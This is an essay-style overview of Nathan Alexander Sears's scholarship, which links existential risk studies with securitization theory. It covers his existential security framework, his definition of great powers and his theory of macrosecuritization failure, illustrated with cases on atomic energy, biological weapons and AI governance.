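# Nathan Alexander Sears between existential risk studies and security studies

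## Existential risk, securitization theory and Sears's career

Nathan Alexander Sears (1987–2023) was a Canadian scholar of international relations. He studied what "security" means once human beings can destroy their own species, and why the most powerful states so rarely act on dangers of that size. To answer these questions, he combined existential risk studies and securitization theory, which had developed separately. Existential risk studies is a young field that grew out of philosophy and examines events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Securitization theory comes from the study of international politics and concerns how governments and others turn an issue into an emergency.

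### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its usual meaning. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss. Genocide is local and "terminal", by which he meant that the victims die or suffer irreversible harm. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

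In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) added a time dimension to the definition, so that a risk counts as existential only if its effects are crushing and reach all, or almost all, future generations. To show why this matters, he borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second also prevents anyone from living later. Extinction is one of four classes of existential risk that Bostrom lists. In the other three, humanity stagnates forever below the level of technology it could have reached, reaches that level in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it in good shape and then ruins its prospects.

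The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a plainer list in *The precipice* (Ord, 2020): extinction, a collapse of civilization without recovery, and a dystopia without escape. His definition is also shorter. The forum essay *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him as saying that an existential risk "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". "Potential" involves a judgement about which futures are worth having, which Sears's own term avoids. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) defines an anthropogenic existential threat as a danger of human origin that could cause at least the collapse of civilization and at most human extinction. This definition excludes asteroids and stable dystopias, and on its face it includes a collapse from which people might one day recover.

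The reason for stressing risks of human origin is that our species has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so a fatal one is unlikely in any given century. We have no comparable record of surviving engineered viruses or nuclear arsenals. In 2013 Bostrom described estimates of 10–20% total existential risk for this century as fairly typical among people who had examined the matter. He admitted that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgement. People who choose to examine the matter may well also be more worried than most already.

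Two university centres provided a base for the field. Bostrom was the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which opened in 2005. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough describes its mission as the study of humanity's "big-picture questions", including the worst dangers humanity faces. According to the institute's closing statement, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 to study such risks and ways to reduce them. It was still operating when the Oxford institute closed.

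### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitization theory comes from the Copenhagen School, the group around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. In a 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde asked how an issue comes to count as a security issue. Scholars had long treated security as a condition that states have to varying degrees, mostly because of their armies.

Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes securitization as a sequence. A securitizing actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that a threat endangers the existence of a referent object, which is something with a claim to survive, such as a state, a nation, an economy or an animal species. The actor then asks an audience, either the public or a group of other powerful people, to accept that normal procedures are inadequate and that extraordinary measures are needed, such as war, special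 powers or the suspension of civil rights. This attempt remains only a "securitizing move" until the audience agrees and the issue leaves ordinary politics.

The model for this is the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a speech act, an utterance that does something in the world, as when someone names a ship. Calling a problem a security problem likewise changes what officials may do about it. Terrorist attacks kill far fewer people each year than road accidents, yet since 2001 governments have fought terrorism with surveillance and war and have left road accidents to ordinary policy. Securitized threats can still be real, but governments may treat a lesser danger as an emergency and a greater one as routine.

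Scholars of securitization disagree about what counts as success. Vuori reports in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024) that some consider the audience's support enough, while others want to see the measures carried out. The disagreement matters for Sears's work because he went on to build a theory of failure on the securitization framework, and such a theory needs a standard of success.

### Why Wæver wanted less security

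Desecuritization is the reverse movement, out of emergency mode and back into normal politics, and Wæver generally preferred it. During the 1980s, reformers had argued that poverty, pollution and human rights were also security issues, hoping to win them the attention and money that armies get. Wæver argued against this in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995). He thought it a logical mistake, because if everything that can hurt a person is a security problem, "security" becomes another name for whatever is good. He also thought it politically unwise, because the word carries a long history of states, enemies and defence, and people in power are best placed to invoke it. A state's representative who uses the word "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary".

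Wæver had Eastern Europe in mind. Communist governments linked public order to the survival of the system, so almost any demand for change could serve as a pretext for repression. Western politicians who favoured détente tried to lower the stakes, hoping that cross-border contacts and talk of human rights might pass as everyday politics. Wæver believed that this helped to soften the regimes before 1989, though he did not credit it with their fall. He summed up the lesson as "less security, more politics!"

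Wæver then gathered several warnings about treating the environment as a security issue. Security has traditionally been a contest of wills, but polluters seldom intend harm. Richard Moss feared that the idea of environmental security would invite centralized state responses, which are poorly suited to global environmental problems. The political theorist Daniel Deudney pointed out that nationalism is closely tied to war and to thinking in terms of "us" and "them", and Wæver added that such thinking draws attention away from one's own share of the damage. He preferred to treat environmental harm as a question of economics.

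Wæver does not argue for ignoring danger. He uses "insecurity" for a threat without a response and "security" for a threat with one, and he thinks the best condition is one in which nobody needs either word. It is less clear how far his case extends to human extinction. The threats that Eastern European rulers proclaimed were largely threats to the rulers themselves. A pandemic that killed everyone would kill the rulers too, so there is less reason to suspect that they are merely protecting themselves, but the worries about concentrated power and about finding an enemy to blame remain.

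### From the nation to humanity

National security takes the state as its referent object and aims to protect its sovereignty. Human security, which the United Nations Development Programme popularized in 1994, focuses on individuals and covers hunger, disease and repression as well as violence. Neither is the same as the security of humanity, which concerns the survival of the species. A famine that kills a million people is a disaster for human security but does not threaten humanity with extinction.

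In 1995 Wæver insisted that the concept of security refers to the state. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), he and Buzan explained that the Copenhagen School had concentrated on states and similar groups because such groups easily cast one another as threats, while claims made on behalf of individuals or the whole world struggle to find an audience. But they also recognized securitization above that level, which they called macrosecuritization.

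A macrosecuritization has a referent object larger than any nation or region, such as a civilization or all humankind. It can also incorporate smaller security claims and rank them, as the Cold War did when it absorbed local conflicts across Asia. Buzan and Wæver proposed four cases: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the "global war on terror". Only nuclear weapons and climate change concern a physical danger to humanity or the planet. The Cold War was a conflict between ideologies that each claimed to be best for everyone, so a macrosecuritization may have very little to do with human survival.

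It also has weaker legal backing. Most states have laws that give officials extra powers in a national emergency, but Vuori notes that international declarations of a climate emergency mainly acknowledge that the threat exists and is serious. For a long time, climate change was described in alarming language but handled with ordinary policy. Power does not guarantee success either. The United States won wide support for its war on terror, but in Indonesia the new message did not take hold as anti-communism had during the Cold War.

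A dangerous laboratory pathogen shows how much depends on framing. In 2002 Bostrom described how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unprotected mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They published the research openly. Mousepox does not harm people, but suppose a laboratory made a similar change to a virus that does.

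In normal politics, health ministries and safety regulators handle this. They tighten containment rules and withdraw some licences, legislators argue about the cost, and scientists who think the rules excessive can say so and go to court. Much of what Bostrom recommended against pandemics fits here, including better disease monitoring, stockpiles of antidotes and quarantine drills. Someone thinking about human security would also ask who lacks vaccines and clinics.

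Now a defence minister announces that a hostile state could use the virus against the nation. Parliament and the voters are the audience, and they might accept secrecy, a ban on foreign researchers and a classified programme to study the virus for defence. Rival governments cannot tell whether the programme is defensive, so they start their own, and more laboratories end up holding the virus. This is the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz described in 1950, in which each state's efforts to protect itself leave all of them less safe.

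If the virus is framed as a matter of humanity's security, it endangers everyone, whoever makes it. Scientists or the head of the United Nations might raise the alarm, and the audience would be governments, above all those with the most advanced laboratories. The extraordinary measure would be one that states normally refuse, such as intrusive inspection of all such laboratories, including their own. It could also be coercive. Bostrom argued, in discussing self-replicating nanotechnology, that other countries might have to use force as a last resort against a state that rejected controls.

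### Two fields that seldom met

Existential risk researchers often talked about security but rarely examined the concept. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, found little sustained work before Sears on what "risk" or "security" meant in the field, or on how the two were related. Most writers assumed that security was attainable and obviously good. Bostrom had come close to the issue in 2002, when he advised a gradual shift from national security through unilateral strength to an integrated international system that could prevent arms races. But he considered the choice of policies beyond the scope of his paper, and that is roughly where a student of international politics would want to begin. Security scholars rarely drew on existential risk research either. Buzan and Wæver cited Rees's book *Our Final Century* in an endnote, alongside the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin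 of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how near it judges the world to be to catastrophe.

Hobson and Corry point to forerunners in the "nuclear realists" of the years after the Second World War: Bertrand Russell, Günther Anders, Lewis Mumford and John Herz, who also described the security dilemma. These writers asked how civilization could survive among states armed with nuclear weapons. Deudney later wrote of "planetary geopolitics", a politics that a worldwide machine civilization had created. Wæver had quoted Deudney's warning against environmental security, so a scholar could evidently connect survival with world politics and still distrust the language of national security. But by 2020 nobody had applied an explicit theory of security to existential risk as a whole in any sustained way.

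Sears came to that task from international relations. He taught the subject for four years at the Universidad de Las Américas in Quito, Ecuador, and returned to Canada in 2016 for a doctorate at the University of Toronto. In 2019–20 he worked in the research and foresight division of Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, as a Cadieux-Léger fellow. His article on existential security appeared in 2020. Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), in *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears*, called it the most cited piece their early-career journal initiative had published. A longer article on international politics in an age of existential threats followed in 2021. He defended his dissertation in October 2022. In March 2023 he travelled to Montréal for the conference of the International Studies Association, the main gathering of his discipline, and presented what Global Policy's *Two meetings*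 calls his "fully formed theory" of why great powers fail to deal with existential risks. He died there on 16 March, aged 35, before the conference ended.

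## How Sears made existential risk a question of security

In *Existential Security*, his 2020 article in the journal *Global Policy*, Sears first limited his subject to anthropogenic existential threats, meaning threats of human origin that could at least bring down civilization. This category is narrower overall than Bostrom's existential risk, but it includes some less severe disasters. For example, a nuclear war that destroyed civilization for five centuries before the survivors' descendants rebuilt it would count for Sears but not for Bostrom.

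Leaving out natural hazards suits a theory of security because governments can bargain with other people, inspect them or threaten them, but cannot do the same with hazards such as volcanoes. The definition covers unintended harm, so it includes climate change as well as war. And because it does not mention humanity's potential, governments that disagree about religion or liberty might still accept it, since they all want their populations to survive.

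The lower limit is harder to draw, because it depends on how much one thinks must break down before civilization has collapsed. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Sears told Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, that the crisis was testing assumptions about how durable societies are. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, quotes him as saying that "we don't need millions dead to put serious pressure on social systems". The remark suggests that a death toll alone is a poor guide to which disasters qualify, although pressure on social systems is far from collapse.

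### One logic, three frameworks

Sears called these dangers matters of security largely because of how he defined security. He argued that it means protecting some referent object from threats to its survival. This logic "is unchanged by variation in its empirical content", as Hobson and Corry quote him, so it works the same way for a state, a person or a species. Several human activities could cause human extinction, so by this definition protecting humankind is a task for security policy in the same sense as protecting a state.

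This shows that existential threats can count as security issues, but not that governments will handle them better as a result. Wæver had the same worry about treating the environment as a security issue. Although the same security logic applies to humanity as to states, humanity has no government, police or army of its own to act on a declared emergency.

Sears then turned to the two frameworks that governments already had, national security and human security. According to Hobson and Corry, he contrasted their scale, their referent objects, the threats each prioritizes and the means each uses. The table adds his own framework, existential security. The entries for national and human security follow ordinary usage, and the entry on who would act for existential security comes from his later work on great powers.

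| | National security | Human security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referent object | The state | Individual people | Humankind |
| Threats | Mainly rival states and armed groups | Hunger, disease, repression, violence | Dangers of human origin that could cause at least the collapse of civilization |
| Means | Armed force, deterrence, alliances | Development, aid, public health, protection of rights | Exceptional measures to protect humanity |
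| Actors | Governments and their armed forces | Governments, UN agencies, aid organizations | States, above all the great powers |
| Time horizon | Usually years to decades | Mostly the present and near future | No limit in Sears's definition |

Human security covers some of the same ground, since a nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of individuals, but Sears thought it had serious limitations for this purpose. One is probably how it sets priorities. An agency that ranks dangers by the harm they do now will spend its money on malaria before a virus that nobody has yet made, and most people would think that right.

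His more serious objection to national security was that applying it could make existential threats worse. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example, because the security dilemma leaves both rivals facing more of the weapons that could destroy them. Lewis-Jones (2025) applies Sears's framework to this case in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, and cites an American war game about a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan, in which three of the 15 runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. The war game shows how two sides that each pursue a national interest can reach an outcome that serves neither. It cannot be used to estimate how probable a nuclear exchange is, because the designers choose the starting conditions and the players know that nobody will die.

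Defenders of deterrence draw the opposite lesson from history. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make their owners cautious, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war against each other. If Waltz was right, national security policy has made a great-power war less likely but more destructive. Whether that is a good trade depends on how low the chance of war is, and eighty years without a nuclear war is a short record for judging it. Even if the risk had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through those eighty years without a nuclear war would have been about 45%.

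The two frameworks need not conflict in the end. Lewis-Jones thinks existential security can succeed only if states see it as part of their national interest, and Belfield credits Sears with seeing that national survival requires humanity's survival. The frameworks still differ on what a state should do when it can gain an advantage over a rival by taking a small risk with everyone's lives.

### Ord's existential security

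Toby Ord also used the term "existential security" in 2020, in *The Precipice*, but he meant "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Reaching it is the first of three phases in his strategy for humanity. In this phase, people must escape the immediate dangers and build institutions and habits that keep later dangers from getting out of hand. The second phase is a long period of reflection on what kind of future to aim for, and the third is the attempt to achieve it.

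Michael Aird explains Ord's idea in the forum essay *What is existential security* and reproduces the arithmetic behind "stays low". If existential risk fell to 1% per century and stayed there, humanity could expect to last another 100 centuries on average, only about 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth every century, from 1% to 0.9%, then to 0.81%, and so on forever, the risks would add up to 1% ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10%. The chance of a catastrophe ever happening therefore could not exceed 10%, and multiplying the chances of surviving each century gives a probability of about 90.46% that it never does. Aird adds that the risk need not fall forever if it is small enough to begin with. At one in 100 trillion per year, it would total about 1% over a trillion years.

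Sears's existential security is a way of making policy, and it includes no such number. A government might adopt his framework, name humankind as the thing to protect, and take drastic measures that fail to reduce the risk. Ord's condition might come about without any emergency politics, through patient institution-building or because technology reaches its limits and stops producing new dangers. The two ideas differ most over a permanent world tyranny. If it kept everyone alive and civilization running, it could satisfy a framework that aims at survival, but for Ord it would be an existential catastrophe.

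Confusing the two therefore hides the question of whether the framework works. If "existential security" names both the policy and the goal, adopting the policy looks like progress towards safety by definition. The confusion also hides a difference in duration. People usually accept extraordinary measures on the understanding that the emergency will end, whereas Ord's condition has to last as long as humanity does. Anyone who confused the two could easily end up asking for a permanent state of emergency.

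Lewis-Jones comes close to merging two meanings of existential security. He introduces it as a framework that competes with national security, then describes it as a state of "high security" that probably requires abolishing nuclear weapons. He faults the liberal international order, by which he means the security arrangements of the US-led Western world, for failing to provide existential security. This could mean that Western governments do not plan for humanity's survival, which could largely be checked by reading their strategy documents. It could also mean that the risk of nuclear war is too high, which calls for an estimate of the risk.

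Readers who meet the term "existential security" through effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, may never come across Sears's meaning. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry, last edited in October 2022, defines the term as "a stable state of negligible existential risk". Aird, however, noted Sears's different meaning in a footnote.

### Why old methods of protection stop working

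Sears's next article, *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, appeared in the *Journal of Global Security Studies* and made a broader case against national security. It rests on historical security materialism, an approach associated with Deudney. The approach echoes Karl Marx in name and structure. Marx thought that an economy's productive forces eventually outgrow the property relations around them, and Sears made a similar argument about destructive forces.

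The "forces of destruction" are the base of his scheme. These are the weapons and other technologies that can do harm on a large scale, and they determine which "modes of protection", political units and beliefs about security are viable. For example, high stone walls protected a medieval town until cannon could knock them down. After that, the town needed either much more expensive fortifications or the protection of a larger state.

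Sears argued that existential threats have changed the material conditions again, and that the mismatch now affects the whole system. Its modes of protection, in his account, are war, military force and the balance of power, in which states arm and form alliances so that none can dominate. Its political units are nation-states in anarchy, which in international relations means only that no government stands above them. The accompanying beliefs are that national security comes first and that each state must rely on its own power.

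States have often preserved the balance of power by fighting, as the coalitions against Napoleon did. But if states with large nuclear arsenals fought to restore the balance, they could destroy every country it exists to protect. An army cannot attack climate change, and a state could defend its borders and still lose its population to an accident in another country's laboratory. Sears called this condition "survival interdependence", and he concluded that security is now better understood as the survival of humanity.

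The interdependence is less complete than the phrase suggests. Climate change harms poor and low-lying countries long before it endangers everyone, and a rich government may reasonably expect to be among the last to suffer. Also, showing that a practice no longer protects people does not show that they will give it up. States have lived with nuclear weapons for eight decades and have kept their armies, alliances and rivalries. The mismatch might end in reform or in catastrophe.

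Sears explored the second possibility in a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations if intelligent life is likely to be common. He suggested that civilizations acquire the technology to destroy themselves before they build political structures that could prevent this, and he called the problem the "anarchy-technology dilemma". The lack of evidence of other civilizations lends his theory little support, because it has many other possible explanations, including that intelligent life is very rare.

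Materialism is slightly at odds with securitization theory. For the Copenhagen School, an issue becomes a security issue because someone presents it as one and an audience agrees. For a security materialist, a hydrogen bomb endangers people whatever anyone says about it. The two approaches are compatible if they answer different questions, one about what can kill us and the other about what governments treat as an emergency. Sears needed materialism as grounds for saying that states were neglecting a real danger, and securitization theory gave him a way to study how they came to neglect it.

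### Which states can destroy humanity

In a 2021 paper, Sears applied the materialist view to the concept of a great power. Scholars usually identify great powers by their armies, their wealth or the status that other states grant them. Sears instead defined a great power as a state whose national capabilities pose an existential threat to humanity. The number of such states then determines the structure, or "polarity", of the international system.

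He tested eight leading states (China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) against nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence. Only the United States, Russia and China qualified, so he described the system as multipolar. Germany and Japan did not qualify despite their wealth, nor did France, the United Kingdom and India despite their nuclear weapons. Sears argued that if a few states can do most of the damage, they also bear more of the responsibility, and he discussed whether they might manage the threats together.

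The test treats very different things as one kind of capability. A president can order a nuclear launch, but climate change builds up from the emissions of billions of people over generations, and no leader can order it. Private companies develop much of the world's artificial intelligence. A government can regulate emissions and AI, but this is a weaker form of possession than having nuclear missiles.

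The cut-off for nuclear weapons is also disputable. Lewis-Jones cites research suggesting that even a contained regional nuclear war could kill as many people as the Second World War and significantly change the climate. Sears's definition of an existential threat requires only the collapse of civilization. If a regional war could cause that, India might qualify as a great power, and so might Pakistan, which was not among the eight. It is also somewhat odd to give states a prestigious title for being able to kill everyone, although Sears's purpose was to identify who should answer for the danger.

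### Toronto and Cambridge

Sears's teaching shows some of what he took from existential risk studies. The syllabus for his summer course at Toronto, *Topics in International Politics II, Great Power Politics* (Sears, 2021), gave ten of twelve sessions to conventional subjects such as grand strategy, alliances and the rise of China. The last two dealt with existential risk. In the first of these, on nuclear weapons, students read Waltz and discussed whether such weapons are a source of peace.

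The required readings for the final session were Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2019 paper on technologies that could make the destruction of civilization likely; Sears's own article on the age of existential threats; and a paper by Steven Bernstein on why great powers have not taken special responsibility for the global environment. Sears also recommended Bostrom's 2013 paper, two works by Deudney, and an article on geoengineering by Olaf Corry, who later became one of his critics. In this course, at least, Sears joined existential risk to the study of great powers and left out the Copenhagen School's securitization theory. The list includes none of that theory's main texts, and it also omits Ord's book.

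Ideas also travelled the other way, mainly through Cambridge. Belfield met Sears in 2019, and they planned two conference panels and a visit to the Cambridge centre for March 2020, but all three were cancelled because of the pandemic. Sears presented his work on existential security to the centre remotely that May, and the talk led to a long debate about securitization and a draft paper disagreeing with him.

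Belfield also credits the 2021 great-power paper with prompting new research. He lists a 2022 work that he wrote with Hua and a 2021 work by Mani and colleagues, both on the physical side of existential risk, meaning who creates the means of destruction, where they are and who owns them. He also cites a 2021 work by Kemp on the political economy of existential risk, that is, who is creating it and in whose interest. Belfield can speak with authority about his own paper, but his claim about the other two is less certain because he was writing a memorial for a friend. Those two also date from the same year as Sears's paper, so any influence on them must have come quickly, or through drafts and conversation.

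EconPapers, an index of economics research, listed nine citations of *Existential Security* in March 2025, but it misses much of the work in international relations, where most of Sears's readers probably are. By early 2023, researchers at the Cambridge centre were discussing his dissertation, and Belfield hoped to bring him there. Sears had also proposed a new paper on artificial intelligence and the "tragedy" of great-power politics, with scenarios about superintelligence and a doomsday machine.

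## Why great powers fail to protect humanity, and how others have used the theory

Sears's 2020 article proposed a security policy for humankind but did not explain why governments so seldom follow one. He took up that question in his dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*. Since the 1940s, scientists and diplomats have repeatedly warned that some technology or process could destroy humanity and have proposed drastic remedies, but states have usually done too little. Sears called this macrosecuritization failure. Macrosecuritization is the attempt to turn an issue into an emergency on a scale above the state.

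Sears counted a case as a failure only if someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue called it an existential threat to humanity and proposed extraordinary action to survive it, and states then responded too weakly to remove the danger or sufficiently reduce it. This test is stricter than the one most securitization scholars use, because Sears also required the measures to work.

### Two narratives inside each great power

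Since no world body can act for humanity, Sears thought humanity's protection depended on the great powers. He argued that when someone calls for that protection, two narratives compete within each great power. In humanity securitization, the threat is the weapon or technology itself, which endangers everyone, and states must restrain themselves and one another. In national securitization, the threat is a rival state, and the government must get ahead of it, often by building that same weapon or technology.

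The great powers can reach a consensus, and macrosecuritization can succeed, if the humanity narrative prevails over the national one. Otherwise, they become rivals over the issue and put their own power ahead of human survival. They fear each other more than the common danger. A single great power can make macrosecuritization fail, since the others have little reason to hold back if they expect it to race ahead.

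Sears named three conditions that determine which narrative wins. The first is how stable the distribution of power is, because a government that expects to keep its place among states can give up a weapon more easily than one that fears a rival is about to overtake it. The second is the power and interests of the domestic groups that try to persuade the state, such as scientists, armed forces and companies. The third is what political leaders believe about the threat. The outcome is harder to predict when these conditions conflict, for example when the president is frightened but the army is confident.

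### Atomic energy, 1942–1946

Sears's earliest case begins with the wartime atomic bomb project. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it, hoping to prevent an arms race. They refused, and agreed that someone should make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. After Hiroshima, many more scientists and politicians called for international control of atomic energy, and some wanted a world government.

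In March 1946 a committee working for the US State Department proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. This was an extraordinary measure because states would have given up control of the most powerful weapon in existence. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June and told the delegates they were choosing "between the quick and the dead".

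The negotiations then stalled over who would move first. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until inspection was working, which meant Soviet leaders would have opened their territory to inspectors while only their rival was armed. Baruch also insisted that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, which meant the Americans would have disarmed without knowing whether anyone else was building a bomb. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

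All three conditions favoured the national narrative. The war had just destroyed the old distribution of power, and the American monopoly on the bomb was bound to be temporary. The scientists who argued for control had less influence than the officials and generals who argued for keeping the lead. According to *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a forum post by a scholar who builds on Sears, Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

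If that is right about Stalin, the idea of two competing narratives describes Washington much better than Moscow, where there was hardly a contest. A simpler explanation for the failure is that even two leaders who feared the bomb more than they feared each other would have struggled to agree on who should disarm or submit to inspection first. Sears's theory adds most in cases where a different argument at home could have changed what a government was willing to risk.

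### Biological weapons and artificial intelligence

In Sears's case study of the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers 1968 to 1972, the great powers did reach an agreement. Britain proposed a separate treaty on germ weapons in 1968, Richard Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969, and the convention opened for signature in 1972. Conditions were favourable because Washington and Moscow were approaching nuclear parity and wanted to ease tensions, and Nixon's government saw little military use for germ weapons when it already had nuclear ones. That lack of military interest also suggests a less flattering reading, in which the United States gave up weapons it barely wanted.

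Sears's third detailed case was artificial intelligence from 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the idea of an AI that escapes human control to a wide audience. Sears counted the case as a failure because states came to treat AI mainly as a source of national power. China, for instance, announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. But Sears defended the dissertation in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and it was early to conclude that states had failed to deal with a danger still in the future. He could reasonably say, though, that the national narrative had so far been more influential.

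### Ten cases and two objections

Sears compared these three cases with seven others that he treated more briefly. The verdicts below follow accounts of his work by Haydn Belfield of the Cambridge centre and the researcher Gideon Futerman. Futerman describes some of the successes as partial. The middle column gives the best-known international response to each issue.

| Issue | Main response | Verdict |
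|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Baruch's plan, never adopted | Failure |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Success |
| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Success |
| Nuclear winter | US–Soviet arms reductions from 1987 | Success |
| Ozone hole | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Success |
| Global warming | UN climate convention, 1992 | Failure |
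| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | 2017 treaty that no nuclear-armed state has joined | Failure |
| Artificial intelligence | Non-binding principles | Failure |
| Climate emergency | Declarations and national targets | Failure |
| Biodiversity loss | Global targets for 2020, none fully met | Failure |

In *Nathan Sears*, Belfield questioned whether the Biological Weapons Convention belongs among the successes. The Soviet Union signed it, cheated, and built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Belfield describes as the only one to approach the destructive capacity of nuclear weapons. The convention had no inspection system that could have caught this. The objection is strong because Sears's own standard requires a response that reduces the danger. One could still defend his verdict because the American programme ended and most of the world came to accept the ban, but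 success would then mean agreement on a rule rather than safety.

This verdict matters because the convention is the only success among the three cases that Sears studied in detail. If it were also a failure, the detailed studies would show what failures have in common, but not that successes are different. Evidence of that difference would have to come from the shorter cases, where causes are harder to trace. The arms reductions of the late 1980s, for instance, owed something to fear of nuclear winter but probably more to Mikhail Gorbachev's wish to end an expensive rivalry.

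Belfield also thought Sears had left out a success, the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit anti-ballistic missiles. They agreed because defences that could shoot down incoming warheads would push both sides to build more of them. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. If its supporters presented missile defence as a threat to humanity, the case belongs in the table and helps the theory. If they argued mainly that limits would make their own country safer, the case shows great powers reducing a common danger without the humanity narrative. Sears's definition does not cover that possibility, since it begins with a call to protect humanity.

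The Non-Proliferation Treaty raises a similar difficulty. It restricts countries without nuclear weapons and lets five states keep theirs, with only a vague promise to negotiate disarmament. The great powers could easily agree to it, since most of the burden fell on others. The 2017 prohibition treaty would have required them to give up their weapons, and they refused to join. National interest may explain both outcomes about as well as competing narratives do.

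### Explanations that rely less on rivalry

In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) argue that modern states fail to protect humanity because of how they think about time. Governments act as though humanity will go on indefinitely, and the system of sovereign states depends on that assumption. A warning of human extinction implies that time may run out, and taking it seriously tends to mean transforming the state system. Policy makers therefore "eternalize" the threat, treating it as something humanity can live with forever. They trace this pattern in the debates on atomic energy in the 1940s and on climate cooperation from 1987 to 1992.

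Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023) had earlier argued that a world of separate nuclear-armed states cannot last. In their view, people will move towards some authority above states if they come to believe that humanity's time is limited. If they go on assuming it is unlimited, they will underestimate the danger and make nuclear war more likely.

The climate talks are a useful test because the Cold War ended while they were under way. If great-power rivalry were the main obstacle, those years should have produced strong action, yet the 1992 convention set no binding limits on emissions. That favours Uchaev and Kvartalnov. But the same great powers agreed in 1987 to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals. Sears's condition about domestic interests can explain the difference, because a few companies made those chemicals and could sell substitutes, whereas every economy depended on fossil fuels. Uchaev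 and Kvartalnov could answer that protecting the ozone layer never challenged the state system. Their claim that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has failed also conflicts with Sears's assessments, though partly because they seem to set a higher standard for success than he did.

Rivalry also does not explain why nuclear arsenals survived the end of the Cold War. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), the article that the forum post summarizes, extends Sears's argument to cover this. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about how dangerous it was. By the time the danger was widely recognized, armies, alliances and habits had formed around the weapon and made it hard to remove.

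The article adds that people see the bomb as making major war rarer but much worse. The risk may look acceptable in any one year, and people alive now get most of the benefit while leaving much of the risk to later generations. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that a nuclear war could well kill them, but few name it among their country's biggest problems. The author expects the same pattern if governments spray sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Temperatures could rise sharply if the spraying stopped, but that would seem unlikely in any given year, so governments might go on burning fossil fuels.

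Lewis-Jones, who cites both the 2020 article and the dissertation, argues that the obstacle to nuclear disarmament is identity. He borrows the idea of ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. NATO calls itself a nuclear alliance, and for decades the United States defined itself partly by opposition to Soviet communism. A routine such as deterrence can meet this need even while it endangers the state's physical survival. Lewis-Jones hopes that liberal states will come to see nuclear threats as a betrayal of their values, and that the great powers will then move to "common security", in which rivals seek safety with one another.

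Sears infers that the desire to survive cannot drive nuclear-armed states, because deterrence endangers their survival, but this does not follow. A government may keep its weapons because it thinks that disarming alone would be even more dangerous. Even if it is wrong, that does not show that it values its identity more than its survival. South Africa secretly built a handful of bombs and dismantled them around 1990, which suggests that a state's attachment to nuclear weapons can end fairly quickly when its security and politics change.

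### Futerman on "Situational Awareness"

In 2024, Futerman made the most direct use of the theory in the debate about AI by applying it to "Situational Awareness", a long essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would soon surpass humans and that the US government would take over its development in a secret national effort he called "the Project". He wanted the United States to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, before China did.

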